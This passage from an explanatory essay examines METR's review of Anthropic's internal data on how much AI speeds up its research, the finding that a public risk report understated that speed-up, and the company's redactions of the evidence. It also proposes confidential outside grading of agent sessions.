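Only the companies can see most of this evidence. Their logs record interventions, abandoned attempts and costs, which outsiders usually have to guess from a finished artefact. A company's account of its own work would be very strong evidence, except that the company has a stake in how capable its AI appears.

An AI company can have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its work. A large speed-up impresses investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined its data. But under Anthropic's own policy, a large enough speed-up brings new obligations, which gives the company a reason to report a small one. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated the speed-up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly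 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers therefore can't correct for bias just by assuming that every company figure is too high.

METR's investigation shows that outside reviewers can compare what AI company staff say with how fast the models are improving. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, measures of training efficiency and figures for spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies do give it access and free use of their models.

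Anthropic kept the right to remove anything from the published version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the company removed from the roughly 100-page report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

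That is a reasonable ground for hiding a training method, but a much weaker one for hiding how many tasks agents attempted, how many they completed without help, and how the mix of tasks changed, since OpenAI has already published some of these figures. Companies could also let outsiders grade a random sample of sessions under confidentiality, as First Proof's referees graded answers without knowing which system had written them. The graders could then publish how often they disagreed with the company's classifier without revealing what the sessions were about.
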